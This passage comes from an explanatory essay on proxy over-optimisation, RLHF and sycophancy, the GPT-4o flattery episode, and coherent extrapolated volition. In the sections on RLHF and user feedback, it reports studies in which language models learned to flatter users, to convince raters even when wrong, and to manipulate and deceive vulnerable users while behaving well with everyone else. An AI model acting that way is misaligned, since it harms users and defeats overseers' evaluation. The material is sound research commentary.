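So far the dieter has stayed the same while the machine misjudged her. Suppose instead that it knows her tastes exactly. She rates water at 6 and cola at 3. If the machine surrounds her with cola and cheerful advertising for a month, she will come to rate cola at 9 and water at 2. Whether it should do this depends on which of her ratings count:

| Ratings that count | Leave her alone and serve water | Change her tastes and serve cola |
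|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 6 | 3 |
| Those she has when she drinks | 6 | 9 |
| Those she would have after the change | 2 | 9 |

A machine that maximises the ratings it receives is using the middle row, so it will change her. Nobody has misreported anything, and a more accurate rating system would only make it easier to change her.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises the problem. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, a person has several possible reward functions, which can score the same event differently, and the machine's actions can change which one she has. The paper compares eight natural definitions of what it would mean for a machine to be aligned with such a person. Each either risks letting it influence her in ways that seem wrong or makes the machine too cautious to be practical.

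The dieter's case suggests why. Scoring by her present ratings protects her from the advertising, but it would also stop the machine from helping her acquire a taste for unsweetened tea. Requiring her past and future selves to agree would block both changes, as well as most education. People approve of some influences on their tastes and resent others, but their ratings don't show which. Coherent extrapolated volition is partly an attempt to distinguish the two.

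### When an imperfect measure does no harm

Schools use test scores and doctors use blood pressure as proxies, and people are generally better off for it. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when optimising such proxies becomes harmful. He starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which several good features of the world compete for limited resources and the proxy counts only some of them. They proved that maximising the proxy eventually drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because the optimiser can keep moving resources from uncounted features to counted ones until there is nothing left to take.

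In Neth's example the two features are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The highest possible true value is about 6.64, with about 3.32 of each feature. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4.

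Whether optimising a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall. On Neth's account, it does harm if the world now contains some of a feature that the proxy omits, and every possible world with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present one. He thinks this is often true. When it isn't, even unlimited optimisation of a crude proxy can be an improvement, as it might be for a country so poor that almost any growth is worth having. Optimisation is also harmless if the proxy and the true value have the same best option. For example, if true value is x + 2y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, optimising a proxy that counts only y gives the best option, because true value is also highest when all the resources go to y.

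Neth's argument against maximising proxies holds up fairly well even if there is sometimes no true quantity for a proxy to stand in for. The students who priced their coffee mugs, for example, may not have had a true price. The argument only requires some worlds to be better than others, and it allows for pairs of worlds that nobody can rank. Neth doesn't object to using proxies to make decisions.

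His results also concern the long run. They don't show how soon true value starts to fall, so it could improve steadily for years first.

### Weaker optimisation

One solution to over-optimising a proxy is to optimise it less. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a machine called a *quantiliser*. It picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might have taken, rather than taking the one with the highest score. In the example with one wild error in a thousand, a random drink from the top 1 per cent has an expected true value of about 1.9, compared with about 0.06 for a random drink from the top one in a million, where nearly all the scores are wild errors.

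A quantiliser also limits the risk of disaster. Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes any action at most 100 times more likely than it was under the trusted source. If the trusted source would do something catastrophic one time in a million, the quantiliser will do it at most one time in ten thousand, however wrong the scores are. But it can never do anything the trusted source wouldn't occasionally have done. Byrnes thinks this is too restrictive for the most powerful systems, which he expects will need to come up with strategies that no person has tried, if only to compete with unrestricted systems.

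Kwa and colleagues mention capping the score so that no error can count for much. This works if the true value has no extremes. But a trading program whose score is the same for a large loss and a ruinous one will take risks that its owner would hate.

Another option is to optimise until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. Neth finds this plausible, even common sense, for public policy. It assumes that people can tell when true value is falling, which is hard if the damage is slow to appear or has several possible causes, and that they will be able to switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious scheme, which reaches the best possible world by repeatedly changing which features the proxy counts. As Neth points out, this requires measuring how much each feature contributes to true value, and anyone who could do that would have little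 need for a proxy.

### Asking first

A machine could also treat the reward function as uncertain. In Van Roy's retelling of the King Midas story, the king wishes for everything to turn to gold, and a genie asks whether he means food as well.

Suppose the machine assigns a 95 per cent chance that the dieter would love a fridge full of cola, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 5 per cent chance that it would wreck her diet, which would be worth −100. Filling the fridge without asking has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If the nuisance of being asked is worth −1, then asking first and filling the fridge only if she agrees has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 1, or 8.5, so the machine asks. A machine that was certain of its first guess would not ask, because her answer could not change its decision.

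Having the machine ask people before it acts probably helps with the worst errors, but it will only ask about possibilities it has thought of. A genie that had never considered that food might matter would grant the wish without asking. The machine also needs normative assumptions to interpret the answer. And because it chooses how to frame the question, a machine that gained from a "yes" might word the question to get one.

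### When to stop updating desires

Byrnes considers a more drastic form of early stopping, which would switch off the process that updates a system's desires but let the system keep learning about the world and acting on what it learns. If those updates push the system towards exploiting its reward function, ending them in time might leave it with decent desires and no wish to do so.

He doubts that a simple cut-off would work, because it assumes that the system learns the intended desire before it learns the flaws in its reward. A system rewarded by people could learn "don't get caught misleading anyone" before "don't mislead anyone", because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it. Then there would be no good moment to stop. A better scheme would block some updates and allow others, as Byrnes thinks the human brain does with compassion.

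Stopping the reward function from updating a system's desires is also dangerous. Suppose the system has ended up wanting "human flourishing", a loose bundle of associations that fit together well enough in familiar situations. New technology will produce situations in which those associations conflict. A person in that position thinks it over, notices how each possibility makes her feel, and extends the idea accordingly, so her reward function keeps guiding her. A system whose reward function no longer updates its desires, or is nothing like a human one, lacks this guidance and may extend the idea in a way that people would find horrifying. The desires it is left with may also depend on the order in which it learned things, which makes the result hard to predict.

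Byrnes therefore sees a trade-off, for which he offers no solution. If a system is updated for too long, it exploits the flaws in its reward function, but if updating stops too soon, its desires are badly defined in new situations. One commenter on his essay is more hopeful about the danger of stopping too soon, because language models already reason sensibly about many strange moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing. Byrnes replies to this kind of argument that the strange cases aren't really new to the models, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A fair test would need a situation that nobody has written about, and it is hard to see how anyone could prepare one in advance.

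## What has happened when products and AI models were optimised for human approval?

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a large scoring model in place of people. Companies have been running a looser version of this experiment on real people for decades. Food manufacturers keep the recipes that sell, social media companies promote posts that attract clicks and replies, and AI developers train models towards answers that people rate highly. Approval is not the only target for any of these companies, but people's responses help decide what stays on the market. Researchers have sometimes asked those people how much they liked the result, or whether they were glad of it later.

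### Eating more without liking it more

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, studied foods made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice the food they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. They designed the meals on the two diets to match in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

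On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 508 kcal a day more, or roughly a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks, and lost the same amount on the other diet. Yet their ratings of how pleasant the meals were differed by only 4.8 points out of 100 between the diets. That could easily be chance, though with 20 people the trial can't rule out a difference of about ten points. They also ate faster on the ultra-processed diet, so the extra food may not have given them more time enjoying their meals.

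Eating speed could account for much of the difference in intake that Hall and colleagues found, without any extra pleasure or craving. Soft food is easy to eat quickly, and people may swallow a lot of it before they start to feel full. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* describes a trial that tested this by comparing two ultra-processed diets, one of which took longer to eat. Participants liked the two equally, at about 70 out of 100, but ate about 365 kcal a day less on the slower one. Hall and colleagues' result may therefore not be a case of wanting without liking, the pattern that some researchers see in animals that stimulate their own brains.

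Energy density probably contributed too. Hall's two diets were equally dense only when counting the drinks, which had added fibre, in the ultra-processed meals. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed food had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. The effect may also depend heavily on which dishes the researchers choose, because participants ate almost the same amount on both diets on the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber with a separate menu.

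A longer trial had milder results. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 overweight adults in England eight weeks each of minimally processed and ultra-processed food, and this time both diets followed official nutritional advice. People lost weight on both, 2.06 per cent on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Before the trial, they got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so a better selection of it improved on their usual diet.

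Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, though their overall ratings of the two diets did not differ significantly. The minimally processed diet helped them more with their weight, and they reported a larger improvement in their control over cravings on it. But it was harder to stick to, perhaps because the food was more trouble to prepare. Of the 12 people who dropped out, ten did so during the minimally processed diet, two in the break after it, and none during the ultra-processed diet.

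Other trials give different estimates of the effect. According to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, nine Japanese men ate 813.5 kcal more a day on an ultra-processed diet, but the trial was tiny and the diets differed a lot in fibre. The same review criticises Hall's trial for using very different foods in its diets, such as ravioli and baked cod. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial of 43 men living at home that found no significant difference in calories, although nobody checked objectively whether they kept to the diets.

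None of these trials measured how much manufacturers had optimised their recipes, or what they had optimised them for. Ultra-processed food is also cheap. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals. The trials do show that people can choose to eat much more of one food than another even if they like it little or no more. A company that measured only how much people ate would therefore overestimate how much they liked its food.

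### Scrolling past one's own limit

The food trials did not ask people how much they would have preferred to eat. Economists have come closer to asking a similar question about social media. In an experiment for *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some people for a limited period to use social media less, and let some people set limits on their own future screen time.

People who had been paid to cut down on social media still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit. People who could set limits on their own use did so, and their screen time fell substantially. Like the students who chose to bind themselves to their original plan of work, they seem to have expected their own present bias. Allcott and colleagues also found that people gave too little attention to how habits form and were partly unaware of their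 own self-control problems.

The experiment took place in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 summary of this research. The summary attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction. SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from a Stanford economics institute, adds that participants reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less with their phones.

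The one-third estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on assumptions about how habit and temptation work. It also treats the preferences of the person who sets the limit as the ones that count, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. That assumption is fairly easy to accept here, since the users set the limits themselves and reported sleeping better. If it is right, people would still choose to spend about two thirds of their current time on social media if they had no self-control problems, which makes "addiction" a misleading word for most of their use.

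Twitter's ranking system chose posts by engagement, meaning responses such as clicks, likes and replies. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared its selection with a list of the latest posts. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the system picked for them.

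Here optimisation seems to have missed even what people wanted at the time. They responded more to hostile posts than to dull ones, but when researchers asked them, they didn't say they wanted to see the hostile ones. The result is about political posts, so it doesn't show whether engagement ranking works well for posts about football or recipes.

Milli and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the system ranked posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Anyone hoping to fix engagement ranking by asking users what they want would have to deal with users' preference for views they share. AI developers ran into the same problem when they began to train models on people's ratings.

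### How agreement gets into the ratings

Developers train models on human ratings because it works. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained with human feedback to those of an earlier model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. That test could be circular, since it used approval to judge a model trained for approval. But the trained models also invented information about half as often when they had to work from a given text, an improvement that flattering the raters would not explain.

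The best-known side effect is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model may agree with a mistaken claim, praise a weak essay or take the user's side in a quarrel.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models (2023)* looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's data, in which people had picked the more helpful of two answers. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people would pick. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on new pairs, about as often as a far larger scoring model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people favoured the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

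Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect once a model optimises for it. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time. A typical scoring model will score that answer higher by log(55/45), or 0.20. A language model that always gives the highest-scoring answer will then give the agreeable one every time.

Training can still favour accuracy over agreement if raters notice accuracy. If they pick the accurate answer 70 per cent of the time, accuracy adds log(70/30), or 0.85, to the reward, which easily outweighs agreement. But on a hard question they may pick it only 52 per cent of the time. Accuracy then adds only 0.08, and the model will give an agreeable wrong answer. On this account, sycophancy should be worst on the questions where people most need help, because there they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

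Two papers from 2026 suggest that ratings are less responsible for flattery than they appear. *From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* examined three collections of ratings and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for correct answers, since a user who is right should usually be told so.

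*Don't Blame The Preferences (2026)* tested three families of open models at successive stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and finally learns from people's preferences. The models were already significantly sycophantic by the end of the second stage, and the preference stage often changed little. For every model, the four most sycophantic training datasets consisted of examples to imitate. The paper concludes that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences.

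This is good evidence about where sycophancy first appears in those models, but it doesn't entirely rule out human approval as a cause. People choose the examples a model imitates, and they may choose agreeable ones for the same reason raters do. Results from open models with published training recipes also don't show what happens when a company trains on feedback from its own customers.

### Training a model to convince

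Raters who can't check an answer have to go by how convincing it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* studied this using questions and programming tasks with known right answers, which let the researchers measure approval and correctness separately. They concluded that training on an imperfect reward had caused the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade raters even when it was wrong.

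They then trained a model on a perfect reward, which it received only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. It got more answers right, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The model hadn't been trained to explain its answers to the questions, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure". A company that judged the models by approval alone might have shelved the more accurate one, with some justification, because a correct answer isn't much use if nobody has reason to believe it.

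Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback from users, rather than paid raters, in several everyday uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get it. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

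A developer could easily miss this. One who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Conversations with other users would look fine, and so would average satisfaction.

The users were simulated, however, and Williams and Carroll built in a group that would reward manipulation. The experiment shows that training can find such a group if one exists, but not how many real users respond to manipulation in this way, or whether real feedback is consistent enough for a model to learn from. It also can't show what manipulated users would think about it a month later, because simulated users have no lives outside the experiment.

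### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI accidentally ran the closest thing to a test on real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

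OpenAI blamed the way it had combined its reward signals. The update added a signal based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers. The company, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that this signal "is often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

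*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's testers said before the release that the updated model seemed slightly "off", though OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. But the company had also tried the update on a sample of users, who responded favourably, and it released the update.

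Users approved of the update in a trial, but users complained about it within days of its release. These may have been different users, since people who dislike a product are more likely to post about it than people who like it. The same people may also have changed their minds. A compliment may be welcome once and tiresome by the tenth time, and a rating of a single answer can't capture that change. This second explanation is consistent with OpenAI's remark that it had failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

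The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the problem than people often assume, because the only account is OpenAI's own, and it describes several changes that combined badly. The thumbs data might have been harmless if OpenAI had given it less weight. It seems clear that the update scored well on a measure of immediate approval, and that people, first the testers and then the public, had to use their own judgement to notice what was wrong with it.

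### Advice that takes the user's side

GPT-4o's flattery was blatant enough that people objected. Users are less likely to notice when a model mildly takes their side in a quarrel, because they usually already believe they are right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or was planning to do. They included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the forum had decided that they had. The models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. Across three sets of questions, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. (This presumably means percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero by construction.)

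They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed what they had done, and half got one that disapproved. On scales from 1 to 7, those with the endorsing model felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

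The other two experiments used imaginary quarrels and found larger effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving answer, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one. Telling people the advice came from an AI system made them think less of it but didn't reduce its effect on them. Many described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair".

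The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read a neutral answer as mild support. So it is unclear how much the endorsing model raised people's confidence and how much the disapproving model lowered it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right, and for them the disapproving model gave the worse advice. The study also measured what people said they would do, and only once, straight after a single conversation.

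Subject to those limits, the experiments come close to showing a conflict between the advice people prefer and their purpose in asking for it. Someone who asks whether she was wrong presumably wants to find out. People gave higher ratings to the model that was less likely to tell them if they were wrong, and because they thought it was objective, they had no reason to suspect a problem. Nobody asked them again after they had made up with the other person or failed to, so we don't know whether they would have minded later.

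### Approval and later regret

Some evidence about regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude using a privacy-protecting tool. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. For example, a woman who cares about a local forest might ask an AI model to write her objection to a development, then submit a text that doesn't express her view.

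Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which would be under 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some of these conversations Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, over 50 or 100 exchanges, and said how long to wait before sending them.

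Among the conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Training on the user ratings or on this model's scores would not reliably have discouraged the behaviour.

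Some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is the clearest case of people getting what they wanted at the time and disowning it later, but it's a small one. The researchers could see regret only if a user returned and mentioned it, so they can't say how common it was, and users who felt fine about their messages had little reason to report back.

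Other users never regretted anything, which may be worse. Some adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated and acted on them. People will probably stay grateful to the model that confirmed such a theory for as long as they believe it. OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction would help with the romantic messages, but these conversations would still count as successes.

It is also possible that some people want to hand over decisions. In one group of conversations, users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday choices. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They point out that adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority, and they count deference as a harm only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values.

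A user who has thought about this and still wants it is getting what she endorses, even if her friends find it creepy. But researchers can rarely tell from a conversation whether she has thought about it. Asking her wouldn't always settle the matter either, because months of deferring to a machine might have changed what she endorses. A better study would ask people what they want from an AI model before they start using it, record their ratings as they use it, and ask them again some months later. Comparing the first and last answers would at least show whose wants had changed.

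### Sycophancy in late 2026

Developers have been working to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode. *This Is a Good Paper, Right? (2026)* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, its next major model, describes a training reward signal aimed specifically against sycophancy. Reward can therefore help to correct a fault as well as cause it, provided that someone has identified the fault and can measure it.

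Sycophancy has nearly disappeared on older tests. *Narration-of-Thought (2026)* tested four recent models on three kinds of question from an earlier set of sycophancy tests, prompting each model in two ways. In 22 of the 24 combinations, none of the answers was sycophantic. The samples were small, and one of the four models graded the answers. According to the paper, the result suggests that the tests have become too easy.

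Models are still prone to sycophancy in longer conversations. *FIGS (2026)* tested eight current models on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26.2 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64.4 per cent. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more.

A single instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. So the models can disagree with users but often don't by default.

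The same instruction made them colder. *FIGS* also includes 110 scenarios in which the user deserves support, and all eight models failed more of these under the instruction. For five of them the increase was statistically significant:

| Model | Withheld deserved support, ordinary prompt | With the instruction to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
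| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |

Grok's low rate of sycophancy looks less impressive given its 26.4 per cent, because it seems to agree less with everyone, including people who are right.

Whether the instruction is worth having depends on the mix of users. For GPT-6 Astra, it removes 24.3 failures per hundred conversations in which the user is seeking unearned approval, and adds 14.6 per hundred in which the user deserves support. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the instruction helps only when more than about 38 per cent of these conversations are of the first kind. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the threshold is 39 per cent. Developers can't tell from users' ratings whether they are above the threshold, because people are pleased to get support whether or not they deserve it.

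## Would extrapolating people's values give a better target?

When someone asks an AI model whether she behaved badly, her rating of the answer is a poor guide to what she wanted from it. To give her what she wanted, the model would have to work out what she would want if she had the information it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target of this kind for a very powerful AI system in 2004.

### What Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate

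Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. An assistant who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by simply handing him box A.

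Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive, and to far harder questions. It asks what people would want if four things about them were different:

- They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They would think faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
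- They would be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred in him, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
- They would have grown up further together. People form their views in company, so the extrapolation has to include their conversations and not just what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

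Extrapolating the dieter's values might remove the craving she disowns and favour water. It might also show that she took up the diet to please someone whose opinion she would soon stop caring about.

Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's values because he expected their present values to contain mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some present practice may look as bad to future generations. A machine that served present values perfectly would preserve that practice. He also thought whoever programmed such a machine had no more right than anyone else to decide its aims.

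He describes an extrapolation by its *distance*, *spread* and *muddle*. At a short distance, a person would agree with the result as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before she agreed, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone will complain whether or not she gets a banana.

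Yudkowsky advises human helpers to extrapolate only a short distance from what a person currently wants. If the person has heard the helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer, because in his view people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for each other's own good.

### What happens when wishes conflict

A wish is coherent if many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on it, with little muddle or spread, and few strongly oppose it. A minority can therefore block a majority. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose 60 people in every hundred hold a wish with a strength of 1, and muddle halves its force, for a total of 30. If ten people clearly oppose it with a strength of 5, their total is 50 and the wish fails.

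Blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the wishes come from people's distant extrapolated selves. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't yet made, the machine should leave the options open. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

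Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, suggests that nearly all extrapolated people might want to avoid becoming paperclips but might not agree on the best pizza toppings.

CEV is also only a starting point. The machine would work out what extrapolated humanity wanted in place of CEV, which might be a different machine, a constitution or no machine at all, and then be replaced by it. This led Yudkowsky to worry, in the same essay, that requiring wide agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, so he demoted his rules about coherence to possible extras. The original proposal therefore left open how the machine should treat conflicting wishes.

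### From reward to CEV

A powerful machine that maximised people's reward might be easier to specify. Would it arrive at the same place? There is a short argument that it would not:

1. A reward function responds to what is happening in and around a person now.
2. CEV is the outcome of a process of reflection that has not taken place.
3. So no circuit in the brain measures CEV.
4. Optimising a quantity very hard brings about something else only if the two still go together at the extremes.
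5. So optimising people's reward would bring about CEV only by luck.

The claim that reward responds to the present is right only if the present includes thoughts. If imagined approval is rewarding, as Byrnes believes, the dieter could get a small reward for imagining that a wiser version of herself approves of her. Her reward function would then respond to her current idea of her extrapolated values, whether or not that idea was right, so a machine that maximised this reward would assure her that her wiser self approved of everything she did.

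Reflection also has some effect on reward. Fred is disappointed when he opens the empty box, and some people who sent romantic messages written by Claude came to regret it. Regret is unpleasant, so the reward signal carries some information about how a choice looks after a little more thought. This gives people something like a sensor for their extrapolated volition, when the extrapolation is short. But people don't regret a choice because of an argument they never hear, so a machine could also reduce regret by keeping such arguments from them.

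The brain might be able to predict the outcome of reflection even if it can't measure it, and perhaps conscience does this. But predictions improve through correction, and people get corrections only on questions that they later think through. Someone's conscience may therefore be well trained on familiar questions, such as whether to break a promise, but untrained on unfamiliar ones, such as how to use the resources of a galaxy.

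People can still care about things that no circuit detects. Some people say they are trying to bring about CEV, which they know only as an abstract idea learned through language. So a brain that learns from reward can come to care about something very remote from reward. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI system to care about CEV, but it doesn't support trying to reach CEV by maximising reward, because people who care about CEV pursue it through their plans, regardless of their reward signals.

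In ordinary life, reward and CEV probably mostly agree, since hunger and loneliness are bad by both standards. They seem likely to diverge under hard optimisation, because an electrode gives more reward than any meal. But this assumes that people would refuse the electrode after full reflection. If hedonists are right that people would instead choose as much pleasure as possible, a machine that maximised pleasure would satisfy CEV by accident. The surveys about Nozick's machine can't rule this out, since respondents thought about it for only a few minutes.

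A better defence of reward is that it probably helped to train the dispositions people rely on when they reflect, such as curiosity, discomfort at being caught in a contradiction, and the wish for sensible people's respect. If so, CEV depends on the reward function after all.

This is plausible as history, but it doesn't follow that more optimisation of reward would improve anyone's reflection. Suppose the dieter gets a reward of −1 for thinking honestly about her diet, because she has to admit a slip, and +1 for a clever excuse. If she chooses by the exp(βQ) rule with β at 1, she makes the excuse 88 per cent of the time. If β rises to 3, so that she follows reward more closely, she makes it 99.8 per cent of the time. Reward can build or erode a capacity for honest thought, depending on whether honesty is rewarded. So the argument survives, with the qualifications that reward is some guide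 to what people would want after a little more thought, and that reflective people might want reward itself.

### Ideal advisers

CEV could still be a good target if there is a fact about what people would want. Philosophers were arguing about this well before Yudkowsky. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of their actions. John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton later developed versions of this idea, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

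The ideal self has to be an adviser, because its own desires would be useless to an ordinary person. For example, a woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time and have no wish to look it up, but could still advise her to do so. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be linked to what motivates her and that her motives improve when she understands the facts.

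Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, set out four of his objections and ask whether they also threaten an attempt to extrapolate one person's volition:

- The adviser's outlook would change over time, so there would be many advisers, and they might disagree.
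- Some lives can be judged only from the inside, and living one can spoil a person's judgement of another. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a monk's life with a soldier's outlook is not much like having been the monk.
- The whole procedure might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to near-perfection might look on an ordinary life as people look on life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

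Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint that these theories remove limitations that play a fundamental role in how people come to value things. This seems right for at least some values. A visit to an ageing parent matters partly because there won't be many more, and an adviser with unlimited time and perfect memory might struggle to see why that matters.

According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati worries instead that an adviser needs emotional capacities the actual person may lack. To understand how a woman's friends feel when she lists their faults, the adviser has to empathise with them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

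Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. She argues that an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she has shown only that such a being is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments concern advisers who know everything, and might not apply to one who knew only as much as the person it advises could know.

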